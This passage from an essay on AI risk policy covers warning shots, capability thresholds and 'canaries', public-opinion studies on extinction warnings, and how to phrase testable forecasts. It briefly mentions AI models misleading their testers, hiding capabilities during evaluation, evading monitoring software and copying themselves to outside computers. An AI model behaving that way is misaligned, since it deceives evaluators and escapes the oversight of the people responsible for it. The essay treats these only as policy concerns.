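Many people who work on AI safety talk about a "warning shot", a visible failure that alarms people without destroying them. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that such events now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but that almost nobody is planning what to do after one. Kingdon would also have advised having proposals ready in advance, and the ozone treaty is the best example of this working. The early nuclear age fits too, since two scholars cited by Hatz found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, such as the Baruch Plan. But that plan failed, so having a proposal ready doesn't guarantee success.

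Nate Soares doubts that an event would help much. In early 2021, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, he advised fellow campaigners to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. Restricting "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous, should have been easy because COVID-19 had killed millions of people, a laboratory accident was one possible cause, and few scientists did such research. But in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares reported that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be much harder because far more money depends on it.

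Readers replied that one failure proves little. Governments acted forcefully after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They also fixed the millennium bug, helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War and set up a system to track asteroids, in some cases before any disaster. COVID-19 is also a poor test, because nobody has established that it came from a laboratory. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for gain-of-function research, though with little coordination between countries.

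The events of 2026 also count partly against Soares. The US government responded to Anthropic's warning about Mythos within two months, without waiting for a disaster. One reader of Soares's post had suggested that a warning shot might make companies slow down even without new laws, perhaps for a couple of years. Companies did slow down, but for days or weeks rather than years.

A harder problem is that people may disagree about whether an event is a warning shot or a minor bug that engineers can easily fix. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*).

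*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists eight conditions that an event must meet to bring about effective limits on AI. The event must be likely, happen early enough for people to respond, make a strong impression, arrive suddenly and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it, turn against further development as a result, and have a suitable policy ready. The table applies some of these conditions to three events from the post.

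| Event | Why people would notice | Why it might not lead to limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone started with AI's help | Widespread illness and death | Investigators may never prove AI's part in it, and doctors would want AI to help fight the disease |
| Armed robots that police use against a crowd | Frightening pictures, familiar from films | People may blame the police or the robot's maker |
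| A cyberattack on fuel or water supplies | Shortages in daily life | People are used to cyberattacks, and companies would offer AI as the best defence |

An attack's effect on daily life seems to matter more than its sophistication. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They did no physical damage, but the company shut its pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

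An alarming event can speed up the activity that the people warning about it want to slow. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by spending much more on science and rockets. The reaction to Mythos was more cautious, but officials focused on hacking and national security. This fits a prediction on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that any clear disaster will probably come from a fairly weak AI and lead to measures that have little to do with superintelligence.

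Preparing for an event therefore requires both drafting a bill and explaining beforehand what kind of failure would be a bad sign, and why. If the explanation comes only afterwards, it will compete with many others. Americans who think AI is developing too fast worry about both jobs and losing control of AI, so after a shock they might agree that something should be done but support very different laws.

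### Tie the warning to a threshold

AI presents governments with the problem Collingridge described, but they have less time to act. In January 2025, about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report, which calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve too suddenly for them to respond.

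A partial solution is to decide in advance which evidence will lead to which action. That requires good indicators, and a predicted date is a poor one. In one survey Yudkowsky cites, AI researchers' answers implied an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Other researchers were asked about every task instead of every occupation, and their answers implied 44 years. The first group had also answered questions about particular jobs beforehand, which may explain part of the gap, but answers that vary this much with how the question is asked are a weak basis for policy.

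Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose looking for milestones that would make many other advances possible, which they call "canaries" after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Researchers first ask experts from several fields what AI would have to achieve before a given event could happen. The experts then draw a diagram with an arrow from each milestone to those it would help bring about. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts only about what they know well, because a machine-learning researcher, for example, can describe the limits of today's methods more reliably than the route to human-level AI.

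Suppose experts want early signs that AI agents could spread from computer to computer on their own. They might list four abilities: finding security flaws, earning money to rent computers, hiding from monitoring software, and carrying out plans that take weeks. If they think the last ability would make the other three much easier, they should watch for it first.

A canary only shows people when to pay attention. Some AI companies have gone further and promised to add particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in 2023 and followed it in May 2025, when it tightened a model's safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous. This handled the evidence dilemma well, because Anthropic treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. But Anthropic wrote the rule, judged the evidence and could change the rule later, so a law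 with outside testers would be harder to weaken.

Thresholds also have problems. Chess showed that a machine may reach a milestone by a method that doesn't work for other tasks. A machine may also become dangerous without reaching the milestone. Models have sometimes misled the people testing them. A threshold may also give officials an excuse to do nothing until someone crosses it, and if they haven't drafted a response by then, they will lose more months drafting one.

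The older cases give little support for keeping quiet until the evidence is strong. In the varnish example, warning twice did more good than waiting, even after some loss of credibility. But warners should ask for less when the evidence is weaker. For AI, that means asking now for outside testing, incident reports and research, which do little harm if the fears prove wrong. Warners can also draft more disruptive measures now, such as a long halt in training, and name the findings that would justify them. People who already think disaster is nearly certain will find this too slow. They can reasonably ask for an immediate halt, but to get one they will have to persuade others to share their estimate.

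### What people do with AI warnings

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Each person read either no headlines or five, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and some also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

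Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce that result. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

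This is good evidence that readers' fear of one kind of danger does not displace their fear of the other. It is weaker evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts governments. A person can give both dangers a high rating without having to choose between them, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money.

Longer texts can change some opinions too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive. The questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

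In the main part of the study, 718 other people read neutral texts about AI. Some texts described AI in human terms, for example as thinking and making decisions, while others avoided such language. The difference had little or no effect on most of the opinions Hou and colleagues measured. People who warn about AI should still avoid human terms where they are inaccurate, but what they claim seems to matter more than how they word it.

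People who know little about the subject may be the easiest to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a March 2026 talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 percent lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, so other people might react differently.

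None of these three studies compared dated forecasts with undated ones, tested different messengers or repeated a warning over several months. They show that a warning can change opinions on the day people hear it, but pacing depends on what happens later. Action also matters as well as opinion, and the climate experiment in 63 countries found that people who pass on an alarming message may not do more about the danger.

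### Rewriting a flat prediction

Suppose a researcher plans to announce in December 2026 that "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2028". If 2028 ends quietly, everyone will remember a false alarm. The researcher could publish this instead (the numbers are invented):

> Unless safeguards improve, there is an 8 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI agent acting against its instructions will kill at least 1,000 people or do $100 billion of damage. During 2027, independent evaluators should test whether any leading model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there for a week. If one succeeds in more than a tenth of its attempts, I will raise my estimate to 20 percent. Governments should then make developers keep such models off the open internet until an outside auditor approves the safeguards. If none succeeds, I will lower my estimate to 4 percent and say so publicly.

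The three percentages have to be consistent. If the researcher thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a model will pass the test, the overall estimate is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 percent.

| Change | Risk to credibility it removes | Force it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A probability instead of "will" | A quiet 2028 no longer proves the researcher wrong | Opponents can say that even the researcher expects no disaster |
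| A definition of catastrophe | People cannot argue afterwards about whether it happened | Serious harm below the limit seems not to matter |
| A test in 2027 | People can check part of the warning before any disaster | Officials have a reason to wait for the result |
| A specific request | Nobody can mistake the warning for a call to ban all AI | It is less stirring, and companies can argue over details |
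| A result that would lower the estimate | The researcher can change course without seeming evasive | A badly designed test could discredit a correct warning |

The test is the most valuable addition because a probability alone is almost impossible to check. If a researcher made ten separate predictions like this one, and 8 percent was the correct probability for each, there would still be a 43 percent chance that none came true (0.92^10). People would need dozens of such forecasts to judge the researcher's accuracy, but they would have the test result within about a year.

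A model's failure on a capability test should reassure people only somewhat, because the evaluators may not have tried hard enough or the model may have hidden what it could do. The lower estimate is therefore 4 percent instead of zero.

Journalists will still shorten the warning, perhaps back to the flat prediction, much as campaigners turned the IPCC's findings about 2030 into a slogan about having twelve years left. The researcher should therefore supply a short version that will still apply in 2029, such as "Keep AI that can copy itself off the internet until outsiders have checked the safeguards". This version contains no date or prediction that could prove wrong, and legislators can act on it.

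Someone who believes catastrophe is almost certain should not say the chance is 8 percent to sound moderate. They can still ask for something specific, name a test, and say which result would change their mind.
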